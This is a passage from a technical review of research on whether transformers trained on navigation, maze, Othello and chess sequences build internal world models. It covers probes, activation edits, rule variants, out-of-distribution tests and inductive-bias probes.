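Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar contrast on grids of 16 points. Each grid's points had new, random names, so the model had to learn the layout from a walk in the prompt. One model was trained to predict the next steps of random walks. Another was trained to read a walk that visited every point once, then give the shortest path between two of them. The researchers erased the internal vectors of all earlier direction words at a chosen layer and asked the models to complete a loop. For loops of four or more steps, the random-walk model always failed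 if the erasure came early and always succeeded if it came at layer 8 or later. By then it had moved the information from the direction words into its internal representation of position. The shortest-path model's accuracy rose only gradually as the erasure moved to later layers, and it depended on the direction words through all 12 layers.

The random-walk model also grouped points by their available moves in its last layers, so this grouping is not unique to Manhattan. On larger grids of 25 points, its next step was valid 98.3% of the time, while the shortest-path model found only 3.6% of the paths from one edge to the opposite one. But the two models had different tasks as well as different walks, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the random data.

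### Maze solvers

A network that can use an internal map may still fail to build one from an altered input. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to write the path through a maze from a prompt listing its open connections, then a start and a target. To see how the model represents the maze, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. Some features represented single connections. Switching one on could make the model plan a path through a wall, as if the prompt had listed an opening there. Switching features off worked less well.

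One of the models that Spies and colleagues studied solved 96.6% of ordinary mazes but failed when the prompt listed more connections than in training. It had learned a separate label for each position in the input and had no trained labels for the extra positions. When the researchers kept the prompt at its usual length and switched on an extra connection inside the model, the model used it correctly in 35% of cases. So the later stages could handle at least some mazes that the model could not read from a prompt, though far from reliably. As with the taxi model, testing only the outputs would have missed this.

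### What the two taxi papers disagree about

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Vafa and colleagues define whether a model has recovered a world by its outputs alone, so the random-walk model fails their standard however good its internal map is. It still makes illegal turns even when its position is reinforced after every move, and the work of Beckmann and colleagues does not change that.

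But Vafa and colleagues also used their control map to argue that the cause is an error in the model's map itself. For the random-walk model, the internal evidence suggests otherwise. Its errors resemble those of the driver who has a good map but is mistaken about the current corner, a possibility the control left out. The model has a world model, though it works much less reliably late in a long trip.

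That rebuttal covers only one of the three models. For the other two, which were trained on shortest paths, the internal tests support the original conclusion. Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

How to fix the model depends on the cause of its errors. A weak position signal calls for training on situations where the signal fades, whereas a wrong map would call for more data about the streets. Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding rides that are still far from their destination after many moves, but they have not trained a model on such rides.

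## Board-game models in positions and variants they never saw

Board games allow tests much like the taxi detours, and a program can check exactly whether each move follows the rules. Researchers can start a game from a strange position, replace some of a model's moves or switch to a variant, then count the illegal moves and the bad ones. The two counts may not rise together, because a model can follow the rules and still play badly.

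### Othello with one opening removed

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs of their own colour on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and all trapped discs change colour. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

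Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares outside the centre. The tokens do not indicate which squares are neighbours or what colour any disc is. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction on new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

In the memorisation test mentioned earlier, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million random games, none of which opened with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. Even if just a quarter of the test games opened with C5 and those games contained all the errors, their error rate would be 0.08%.

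The result rules out memorised sequences, but it says less about unfamiliar positions. Li and colleagues point out that different sequences can lead to the same board, so some boards from the missing games probably did occur in training. C5 also still appears as a later move, which gives the network plenty of examples of when it is legal. And the four openings are rotations or reflections of one another, so the missing games contain no new kind of position. (The network could not exploit this symmetry without first learning the layout of the board.)

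### Random games and championship games

Li and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on about 112,000 games from human championships, and its top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then evaluated both Othello networks with their compression and distinction tests, described above for the taxi models.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
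|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random games was close to perfect, and did much better on the compression test than the taxi model trained on random walks, which scored 0.50. The championship network failed this test on nearly every pair of move sequences that led to the same board.

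Vafa and colleagues also ran their detour test on both networks, again using random and adversarial detours. The table gives the percentage of games that stayed legal to the end, with standard errors of up to five percentage points.

| Detours | Training games | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Championship | 100 | 66 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Random | Random | 100 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 99 |
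| Adversarial | Championship | 100 | 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial | Random | 100 | 98 | 99 | 96 | 97 |

The championship network's 100% completion rate without detours may mean very little. If the networks always played their most likely move, as the taxi models did, every game without a detour was the same game. A full game has 60 moves, so at a detour rate of 1% about 55% of games would have no detour. The championship network completed 66% and 70% of games at that rate, which suggests that it usually failed after a detour.

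The network failed partly because it learned from the games of championship players, who rarely make legal but bad moves. Li and colleagues say it learned good moves rather than the rules. As with the shortest-path taxi models, training on such games makes its distinction recall look worse than it should. But this does not explain the detour results, where the network itself chose illegal moves in positions that experts would hardly ever reach.

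The amount of data is another possible reason. The random set has almost 180 times as many games, so we cannot tell from these two networks whether the number of games or their kind matters more.

### Many more human games

Balogh and Jelasity varied the number and kind of games they used to train chess models. When the models were tested on new games of the kind they had trained on, the number of training games mattered far more than the kind. Models trained on 500,000 games made illegal moves about 3.6% of the time, whether the games were random or human. A model trained on 10 million random games and another trained on 16 million human games both had error rates of about 0.15%.

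They then set these two larger models against an opponent that always played the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply. Each game began with an opening from the model's own training data. The model trained on random games eventually failed in 97% of games, compared with about 38% for the model trained on human games, which is the reverse of the Othello result. Part of the gap may come from game length. Against an opponent that moved at random, games lasted about 107 moves for the model trained on random games and 50 for the other, so the first had more chances to make an error.

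The human-game model became much less reliable when its games began with random legal moves. The table gives the percentage of games in which it failed.

| Opening | Opponent seeking illegal replies | Opponent moving at random |
|---|---|---|
| From training games | about 38 | 11 |
| 20 random moves | 67 | 24 |
| 40 random moves | 79 | 36 |
| 60 random moves | 86 | 50 |

Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the model had seemed reliable because it concentrates on a few strong moves, which keep the game close to positions from its training data. A random opening leads the game away from those positions. A model trained on a large collection of human games can therefore resist a determined opponent fairly well, but much of this resistance depends on a familiar opening.

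### A chess network that receives the board

All the models so far had to infer the position from a list of moves. The transformer in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) instead receives the current position as a line of text that lists every piece and its square. It has 270 million parameters and outputs one of 1,968 possible moves.

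Unlike a pure predictor of game transcripts, the network never has to track the board. Each input contains the true position, so a detour cannot make it lose track of the game. It was also trained to predict the move that the engine Stockfish rated highest, rather than the move a person played, in about 525 million positions from games on the chess site Lichess. The experiments test whether a network that is given the position can apply the rules, and play well, when that position is unlike any in training.

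To keep some kinds of position out of the training data, Mészáros and colleagues removed every board on which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. In ordinary chess, this happens only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece. The filter removed about 2.5 million positions, roughly one in 200.

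They tested the network on these kinds of boards, on puzzles with a single clearly best move, and on starting positions with the back-row pieces shuffled. The most extreme boards had the two kings, two to four white rooks and up to 15 white knights. The procedure did not restrict the network to legal moves. The table gives percentages, with move quality rated using Stockfish.

| Positions | Legal move | Engine's first choice | Among engine's top three |
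|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 | 87.2 |
| Ordinary test positions | 100 | 56.3 | 79.5 |
| Puzzles with impossible-in-training boards | 99.6 | 67.7 | 84.8 |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2 | 30.5 | 39.5 |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6 | 30.6 | 45.5 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 | 52.2 |
| All kinds of shuffled starting positions | 97.0 | 22.8 | 49.9 |
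| Many knights and rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The first column measures rule extrapolation, which the formal-language experiments also tested. The other two concern what Mészáros and colleagues call strategy adaptation, the ability to find good moves when changed conditions make familiar strategies less suitable.

Rule extrapolation worked well on most boards. All four illegal moves on the altered puzzles involved a pinned piece, one that cannot move because it shields its own king from attack. Pinned pieces appeared in 342 of these puzzles, so even this more complicated rule rarely caused an error.

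A high score on shuffled starting positions is easy to get. The pawns stand on their usual squares, so each can move forward one or two squares, and a program that always advanced the same pawn would score 100%. On the 959 Chess960 positions, the network made 851 legal pawn moves and 74 legal knight moves. The other 34 moves were illegal, and nearly all of them must have been attempts to move pieces other than pawns. So almost a third of the network's moves with those pieces were illegal, although 96.5% of all its moves were legal.

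Move quality is harder to judge, because a move can be good without being the engine's choice. A player with three queens often has many ways to win, and an opening position usually has several sensible moves. The puzzles give the cleanest comparison because every move except the engine's choice is much worse. On the puzzles, agreement with the engine fell only from 70.5% to 67.7%, and the share the network solved to the end fell from 58.8% to 54.7%. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, differences this small could be partly due to chance. On the boards full of knights and rooks, more than 90% of the network's moves were legal, but only 13.8% were among the engine's top ten.

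### Whole games of Chess960 and Horde

Full games are a harder test of strategy because one weak move can spoil many good ones. In Chess960, the back-row pieces start in a random order, with a few restrictions, and the aim is still checkmate. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king. Black has the usual pieces and wins by capturing every pawn, while White tries to checkmate the black king.

Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, set to levels 0 to 4 out of 20. For Horde, they used Fairy-Stockfish, which supports chess variants. Each pair of players played 100 games. The network also played against people and other programs on Lichess. The tournament scores in the table count a draw as half a win.

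| Game | Legal moves in tournament | Tournament score | Place out of six | Lichess rating | Share of Lichess players rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.92% | 61% | 3rd | 1550 | 48.5% |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 36% | 5th | 1571 | 42.9% |
| Horde | 95.96% | 15% | 6th | 1178 | 8.4% |

In Chess960, the network kept to the rules almost as well as in standard chess but scored far worse against the engines. It extrapolated the rules without adapting its strategy much. In Horde, it was worse at both following the rules and playing well. An error rate of 4% means more than one illegal attempt on average over 30 moves.

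The network did win 31 of 250 Horde games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (The paper's text reports 76 wins for Black, but its results table shows that this is the total for both colours.) Mészáros and colleagues find it notable that the network could play Black, whose goal is new. But capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too, so winning a few games by capturing may not require much adaptation.

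On Lichess, the network's standing was only slightly lower in Chess960 than in standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also depend on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so shuffling the pieces weakens both sides, whereas Stockfish searches for good moves the same way in both games. This is plausible, but the opponents were very different. People made up 14% of them in standard chess and 57% in Chess960, and the average opponent was rated 1572 in standard chess and 2041 in Chess960. Each of the network's ratings also comes from only 100 games, or 50 for Horde. The tournaments are better evidence because the network faced the same engine levels in standard chess and Chess960.

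Neither variant changes much about how the pieces move, and the position in Horde makes it obvious that the game is unusual. Co and Konuganti test language models with a different kind of change in *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*. In atomic chess, a capture also destroys neighbouring pieces, but the board, pieces and notation stay the same, so a fair test has to state the new rule.

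### Predicting a weak player

A network trained on human games can also play badly because it predicts what a weak player would do. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found evidence of this in two transformers trained on 16 million Lichess games. They received the written moves and predicted the next character, so unlike the network of Mészáros and colleagues, they only predicted transcripts. The larger one, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 69.6% of its games against Stockfish at level 0. When the games began with 20 random moves, its win rate fell to 16.7%.

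Random moves can leave one side far ahead, but if they favour neither player on average, they should pull the win rate towards 50%. The network must therefore have played much worse than usual. One explanation is that it could not handle unfamiliar positions. Another is that it was predicting the moves of weak players. Next-token training rewards accurate prediction of the next move, however bad that move is, and strange openings are more common in weak players' games, so the best prediction after one may be a weak move.

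Evidence that a player is weak can add up quickly. If one player in ten is weak, and weak players make an odd move 5% of the time and strong players 1%, each odd move multiplies the odds that the player is weak by five. Ten in a row raise those odds from 1:9 to more than 1,000,000:1. An ideal predictor would then expect weak moves, even if it could also predict strong ones.

Karvonen tested this explanation by editing the networks' internal activations. He averaged the activations between turns 25 and 35 over 2,000 games by high-skill players, did the same for 2,000 games by low-skill players, and took the difference as a "skill" direction. Adding this direction should make a network predict stronger play, and subtracting it should make the network predict weaker play. The table gives win rates in percent against Stockfish level 0 over 5,000 games, with a draw again counting as half a win.

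| Network | Start of game | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | Normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 16 layers | 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers | Normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 8 layers | 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

After random openings, the edit that added skill restored half of the larger network's lost performance and slightly less than half of the smaller one's. It helped only a little from the normal start, as expected if the networks were already predicting reasonably strong players there. The edit gave the networks no new information about chess, so they must already have had some of the ability missing from their play after random openings.

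Karvonen also trained a probe to classify players as low or high skill from the network's activations. The probe labelled 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low skill. This fits the explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the edit because the probe had only two possible labels and these games were unlike the ones it was trained on.

A model that plays poorly after an odd opening may therefore still be able to play well and be accurately predicting how such a game would continue. But half the loss remained after the edit, either because the edit was too crude or because the networks were worse at unfamiliar positions. Imitation of weak players also cannot explain the results of Mészáros and colleagues, whose network learned from a single strong engine.

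Predicting a weak player's moves also can't easily explain illegal moves. Weak players' games on Lichess follow the rules too, so a model that predicts a weak player's moves should produce bad but legal ones. Random openings led Balogh and Jelasity's model trained on human games to make illegal moves. A more likely cause is that the model failed to track the board correctly or had not fully learned the rules.

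## How board representations change when the rules change

Researchers have to look inside a board-game network to find out why it makes illegal moves. Several groups have decoded the board state from the activations of Othello networks, edited that representation and traced the neurons that compute it. More recent experiments change the rules and check what happens to the representation.

### Reading and editing the board

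Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations of their eight-layer network. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Adding one layer to the probes cut the lowest error rate to 1.7% for the network trained on random games and 9.4% for the one trained on championship games, compared with about 25% for an untrained network.

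Researchers tested whether the network uses this board by editing it. They adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe classified one chosen disc as the other colour, and repeated this at every later layer because the next layer tended to change the disc back. They then took the network's top predictions, as many as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. Editing cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach. Each illegal move in the list displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means an average of 0.12 is about one illegal move in every 17 boards.

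Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes can read the board from the network when each square is labelled mine, yours or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% when the labels were black, white and empty. A disc that stays black is "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" one move later. If the network stores "mine" along some direction, the reading for this disc changes sign with every move, so no single direction can represent black. A nonlinear probe can still recover the disc's colour by also reading whose turn it is.

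A linear board representation can be edited by adding a vector. The games start with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Suppose Black opens with C5, which captures D5. White now has a single disc, on E4, and can play C4, C6 or E6, each of which traps one black disc. To turn D5 white again inside the network, one scales the direction for "D5 is mine" ("mine" means White's, since White is about to move) and adds it to the residual stream at every layer. On the edited board, C6 is no longer legal, because the disc it would have trapped is now white. But B5, D3 and F5 become legal, because each would trap a black disc against D5. No real game reaches this board, since Black's first move always captures a disc. In 1,000 test positions, edits of this kind cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's colour, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased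 a disc.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether the 192 directions (64 squares times three states) have anything in common. They fitted a probe that reads the board by combining one vector for each square with one for each state. It was 99% accurate with 52 numbers per square and two per state. Edits based on the probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. The reduction is modest, though, because 52 × 2 = 104 dimensions is not far below the 128 that 64 unrelated squares would need. They also picked the best edit strength separately for each test position, which makes the results look better.

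Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of about 20 million random games, all seven made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. With two million games, their error rates were between 8% and 17%. Earlier training on ordinary text often worsened performance. When the models had to produce two moves instead of one, even those trained on the full set had error rates of 3% to 6%.

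Yuan and Søgaard wanted evidence for an internal board that did not depend on probes, which can pick up spurious correlations. They looked for a linear map from one model's final-layer vectors to another's and found that the vectors matched closely. They regard this as stronger evidence than the earlier probes provided. But the final-layer vectors determine the next-move predictions, so models that predict the same legal moves should have similar vectors there, however they arrived at those predictions. The study convincingly replicates the behaviour but adds less evidence that the models represent the board.

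### Many local rules

None of this explains how the network works out the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) reports many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. Under one rule, if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 both hold discs, then B4, C4 and D4 count as the opponent's. This is often right, because A4 may well have captured B4 and C4 by trapping them against D4. But A4 may have been legal because of a capture in another direction, and then B4 or C4 can still be "mine". In such cases the rule pushes the network's representation of the board towards the wrong answer, and later layers correct it.

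Lin and colleagues found something similar in how the network turns the board into moves. They counted 1,036 patterns, each a line of discs that makes a particular move legal, with 15 to 18 for each square. Neurons in three of the later layers covered 75% of these patterns. Each of these neurons responded almost exactly when the board contained a pattern from its own group. Switching off one of them typically lowered the probability of the move it supports by only about 1.5 percentage points, but hardly changed the probabilities of other moves.

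*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) fitted a small decision tree to each neuron, at most four yes-or-no questions deep, to predict the neuron's activation from the board. In one late layer, the trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons well (R² above 0.7). The researchers then switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time, on the 48 playable squares outside the central 4 × 4 block. The move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% where a different pattern made it legal. So the neurons do what their trees describe, but in most positions the move kept a fair amount of its probability. Singh and colleagues think this suggests that the network has other mechanisms their method misses.

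The "bag of heuristics" finding is compatible with the finding that the network has an internal board. A network that assembles its board from hundreds of small rules still represents the board, and the edits show that later layers use this representation. It therefore counts as a world model on the definition used here.

A move in Othello is legal exactly when at least one of its 15 to 18 patterns is present, so a network with a detector for every pattern would have the complete rule for each square, not just rules of thumb. This may also be why edits work on impossible boards, since each detector depends on only one line of squares, whether or not the rest of the board could occur in a game.

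Rules like the one for A4, which are genuine heuristics, matter more for altered games because they give the right board only if their mistakes cancel out. An unusual sequence of moves could make several of them fail at once. Lin and colleagues suggest that this might explain the network's rare illegal moves, though they had not examined those errors. They also could not rule out that the network has a compact algorithm as well as the rules.

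A reader of their post suggested why a transformer might need such rules. A person updates the previous board after each move. A transformer that finishes computing its board at the fifth layer can't do this, because it can read the finished boards from earlier moves only after that layer, when its own board is already complete. It has to work from partly computed boards, and "probably this colour" is a natural way to represent a square on them.

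There is also evidence that the network sometimes finds legal moves without first working out the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the network often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board. Most squares are full by then, so simpler cues may be enough, such as whether an empty square has the right neighbours. Yet editing the network's internal board still worked in these positions, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network probably uses both the board and the simpler cues, like the mixtures of mechanisms described at the start.

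### Two rule sets in one network

Chawla and colleagues trained networks of the same size on two games at once, with 20 million sequences from each. One game was always standard Othello in the experiments described here. The other was one of three variants:

- **NoMidFlip** flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. It matches standard Othello until a move traps three or more discs in a row.
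- **DelFlank** allows a move next to any of the player's own discs, and removes trapped discs from the board instead of flipping them.
- **Iago** has the standard rules but scrambles the tokens, so that the token for one square in standard Othello stands for another square in Iago.

Each network predicted moves almost perfectly in both of its games. Chawla and colleagues fitted separate board probes for each game and compared their directions. The cosine similarity was about 0.95 in the early and late layers for standard Othello and NoMidFlip, and about 0.67 for DelFlank. Editing the board representation in one game with the other game's probe worked nearly as well as using the matching probe, even for DelFlank. Each network evidently uses one main format for the board under both sets of rules.

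For Iago, the raw similarity was about 0.03, no better than chance, so the network does not use the same directions for the same square in the two games. The researchers then looked for the rotation that best lines up one set of directions with the other at each layer, and the similarity rose to 0.98. The baseline for shuffled directions was 0.68, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has a lot of freedom to make 192 vectors match. They also fitted a single rotation for all layers, fed the network a standard game and rotated its activations partway through. The network then predicted the right moves for the corresponding Iago game, almost perfectly at every layer but the last. The two boards thus have the same internal arrangement, although they lie in different directions. This is a weaker kind of sharing than with NoMidFlip, since two separately learned copies of the same game might also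 match after a rotation.

A shared board representation creates a problem when a sequence of moves is legal in both games but leads to different positions. The best prediction is then a weighted mixture of the two games' legal moves. Suppose both games are equally likely, standard Othello allows eight moves and NoMidFlip allows ten, with six in common. Each of those six moves should get 0.5/8 + 0.5/10, or about 11%. A move legal only in standard Othello should get about 6%, and a move legal only in NoMidFlip should get 5%.

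The network handles this with a small circuit in its middle layers. Neurons in the fourth layer compute a signal for the squares where the two games would have different discs, and almost none for other squares. One attention head in the fifth layer passes this signal to the neurons in that layer, which use it. To test the circuit, Chawla and colleagues measured how the network divided probability between moves legal only in standard Othello and moves legal only in NoMidFlip. Without an edit, 48% of this probability went to the standard Othello moves. Pushing the circuit towards standard Othello raised that share to 68%, and pushing it towards NoMidFlip cut it to 1%. The same kind of edit to the next most important head had no effect.

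With DelFlank, the network settles on one game much earlier. DelFlank allows so many moves that a random game soon includes one that is illegal in standard Othello. Of 20 million DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 to be legal in both games at move 5, about 19 at move 10, and at most one after move 12. A longer sequence that is legal in both is therefore almost certainly standard Othello. On these sequences, the standard probe still read the board with about 99% accuracy in the fifth layer, but the DelFlank probe was only 67% accurate. When the researchers pushed the second layer towards DelFlank, the network favoured DelFlank moves and the DelFlank probe's accuracy rose to 77%. The fading of the DelFlank board isn't a failure here, because the training data make DelFlank extremely unlikely for these sequences.

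These networks all trained on millions of games under both sets of rules, so the experiments show how a network organises rules it has already learned. They do not test whether a network trained only on standard Othello could learn a new rule. They also cover only one network size, two games at a time and equal amounts of data from each. A shared board representation might give a network a useful starting point for learning a third game, but that would need a separate test.

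### Simpler rules make the board harder to edit

Brodjian and colleagues trained a separate network for each set of rules, which shows how the rules affect what a network learns. They simplified Othello in two ways. One change, adjacent placement, lets a player place a disc next to any disc of their own colour. The other removes flips, so discs keep their colour for the whole game. They tested each change alone and both together.

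The table gives two scores for a linear probe that reads the board, one using only the list of moves and one using the trained network. A score of 0 means the probe does no better than guessing each square's most common state, and 1 is perfect. The edits change the colour of one disc after 20 moves, and their scores run from −1 (the predictions fit the original board) to +1 (they fit the edited one). The linear and gradient edits follow directions from probes. The overwriting edit replaces the whole vector at one layer with the output of a small network that learned to produce activations from a board.

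| Rules | Read from moves | Read from network | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

The board is easy to read from every network, but all three edits work well only in the standard network. Some of the middling scores, such as the +0.35, varied a lot between training runs. In the standard network, the linear and overwriting edits work best after the fourth and fifth layers and fail from the sixth onwards. This is consistent with the network assembling the board by the middle layers and having already used it by the later ones.

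Brodjian and colleagues explain the differences by arguing that a network needs to keep only the distinctions that affect future moves (its causal states). Under simpler rules, a summary simpler than the full board may predict those moves just as well. In the extreme case, standard placement without flips, every game fills the board with the same checkerboard in a different order, so a disc's colour follows from its square. The network never has to represent colour separately, and the training data do not determine what it should predict if a disc has the wrong colour.

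With adjacent placement and no flips, colour matters because players need to know which discs are theirs, but these are just the discs they have placed plus two from the start. A network could find all the legal moves by marking the neighbours of every second move in the list and removing the occupied squares, without assembling a board. Attention is well suited to this kind of lookup. The shortcut fails when discs flip, because a disc's colour then depends on everything that has happened around it. A move flips 2.2 discs on average in the standard game but only 0.27 under adjacent placement, so the pressure to track colours is much weaker under adjacent placement. DelFlank, whose boards Chawla and colleagues could edit, also uses adjacent placement. But trapped discs disappear in that game, so a list of past moves is not enough to tell which discs remain.

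This explanation is plausible but unproven. Without flips, changing one disc's colour always produces a board that no game can reach. This makes the test harder, but it can't fully explain the failures, because under adjacent placement with no flips, an overwriting edit fitted to a single point in the game scored +0.86 on boards that were also unreachable.

### What a probe or an edit can establish

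We can't infer anything about training from a perfect probe score in the two no-flip games, because the same probe can read the board directly from the moves and, for the checkerboard game, even from an untrained network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing every probe score between a floor, the score achievable from some simple input alone, and a ceiling, the best score the full input allows, and judging the probe by how much of the distance between them it covers. Garg rechecked four well-known claims about what language models represent, including one about the Othello board, against a floor computed from the input text. Some of the claims held, while the text itself largely explained others.

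Measuring scores this way changes how Brodjian and colleagues' networks compare. The ceiling is 1, because the moves fully determine the board. With the score from the moves as the floor, the standard network covers (0.975 − 0.792)/(1 − 0.792), or 88%, of the distance from floor to ceiling. Under adjacent placement the figure is 53%, although the raw score is nearly as high. With adjacent placement and no flips it is zero, and for the checkerboard game the floor already equals the ceiling. This calculation is rough, because other floors are possible, but it suggests that readability declines along with editability once we subtract the score from the moves.

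A probe's score also depends on its labels. The model's representation of the board seemed nonlinear when researchers used linear probes for "black" and "white", but Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked with the labels "mine" and "yours". A poor score may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong labels.

Edits give better evidence that a network uses the information a probe reads. A successful edit shows that later layers respond to the information in that form, but the network may also have other routes to the same prediction, as the endgame results illustrate. A failed edit is harder to interpret. Under adjacent placement, edits along the probes' directions worked poorly but overwriting the vector succeeded, so the network could still make predictions from a new board even though the probes did not show how to write one.

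### Detecting illegal moves

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) keeps the standard Othello board and rules, unlike the experiments above, and tests whether the network's activations distinguish illegal moves from legal ones. It considers three kinds of illegal move: moves to an occupied square, moves to an empty square that capture nothing, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and tell the three kinds apart.

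They also built a detector of illegal moves that needs no labelled examples. It measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next and compares this with the normal distance at that stage of a legal game. The score is high when the distances shrink, relative to that norm, from the suspect move onwards. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 76% for moves that capture nothing but only 60% for moves to an occupied square. Measuring the distance between features from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Spies and colleagues used on mazes, raised the overall figure to about 75%.

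These scores are too low to detect violations reliably, and legal and illegal moves still overlap heavily. The detector also compares the four turns before the suspect move with the four turns starting at that move, so it can flag a violation only after the game has continued. Cao and colleagues did not edit the activations, so it is still unclear whether the network uses any of this information to predict the next move.

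## Whether models reuse what they learned for new questions about the same world

In the tests described so far, models still had to predict the next token, even when the input or rules were odd. In the remaining kind of alteration, the model has to answer a new question about the same world, such as which player has more discs on an Othello board.

Vafa and colleagues built a test for this, which they call an inductive bias probe, in the same study as the five-position walker. Unlike other probes, it does not read internal activations. They fine-tune a pretrained model on many small made-up datasets in which the answers depend only on the state, then examine its answers for unlabelled inputs.

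### No free lunch

The test starts from the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Loosely, if any function at all could have produced the data, all learning algorithms do equally well on average at predicting outputs for unseen inputs.

The walker's histories "right" and "right, stay" both lead to position 2, while "right, right" and "right, right, stay" both lead to position 3. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label these four histories with zeros and ones. If the training data give the labels of "right" and "right, right, stay", four of the 16 labellings fit, one for each combination of labels for the other two histories. Any guess a learner makes about one of those two histories is therefore correct in two of the four labellings.

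Now suppose the label depends only on the position. Then only four of the 16 labellings are possible, and the two known labels determine the rest. A learner that gives "right, stay" the same label as "right" will always be correct. Another learner might use the last token instead and give "right, stay" the same label as "right, right, stay". It fits the training data just as well, but it is correct only when the two positions have the same label, which is half the time.

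On this view, a world model restricts which functions are possible. If a network has learned the world, its inductive bias should include a preference for functions of that world's state when it generalises from limited data.

### Two scores for the guesses

Write φ(*x*) for the state that input *x* leads to, and *m̂*_D(*x*) for the model's answer after fine-tuning on dataset *D*. For binary answers and finitely many states, Vafa and colleagues define an inductive bias towards respecting state (R-IB) and one towards distinguishing state (D-IB):

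$$\text{R-IB}=\Pr\big[\hat m_D(X_i)=\hat m_D(X_j)\;\big|\;\phi(X_i)=\phi(X_j)\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-\Pr\big[\hat m_D(X_i)=\hat m_D(X_j)\;\big|\;\phi(X_i)\neq\phi(X_j)\big]$$

The probabilities are taken over random datasets and random pairs of inputs. The scores resemble the compression and distinction tests from the taxi study, but they compare answers to new questions rather than continuations.

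With two positions, there are four possible datasets. The table shows how each learner would label the four histories, in the order given above, after seeing the labels of the first and last.

| Label of position 2 | Label of position 3 | Goes by position | Goes by last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 |

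The learner that uses position always gives matching answers for the first two histories and for the last two, so its R-IB is 1. The other learner does this in only two of the four datasets, so its R-IB is 0.5.

D-IB uses the four pairs that mix the positions. The first learner gives different answers to each such pair in half the datasets, so its D-IB is 0.5. It cannot do better, because the two states get the same random label in the other half. The last-token learner never gives different answers to two of the four pairs, and gives different answers to the other two half the time, so its D-IB is 0.25. Both scores are needed because a learner that gave every history the same answer would have an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0.

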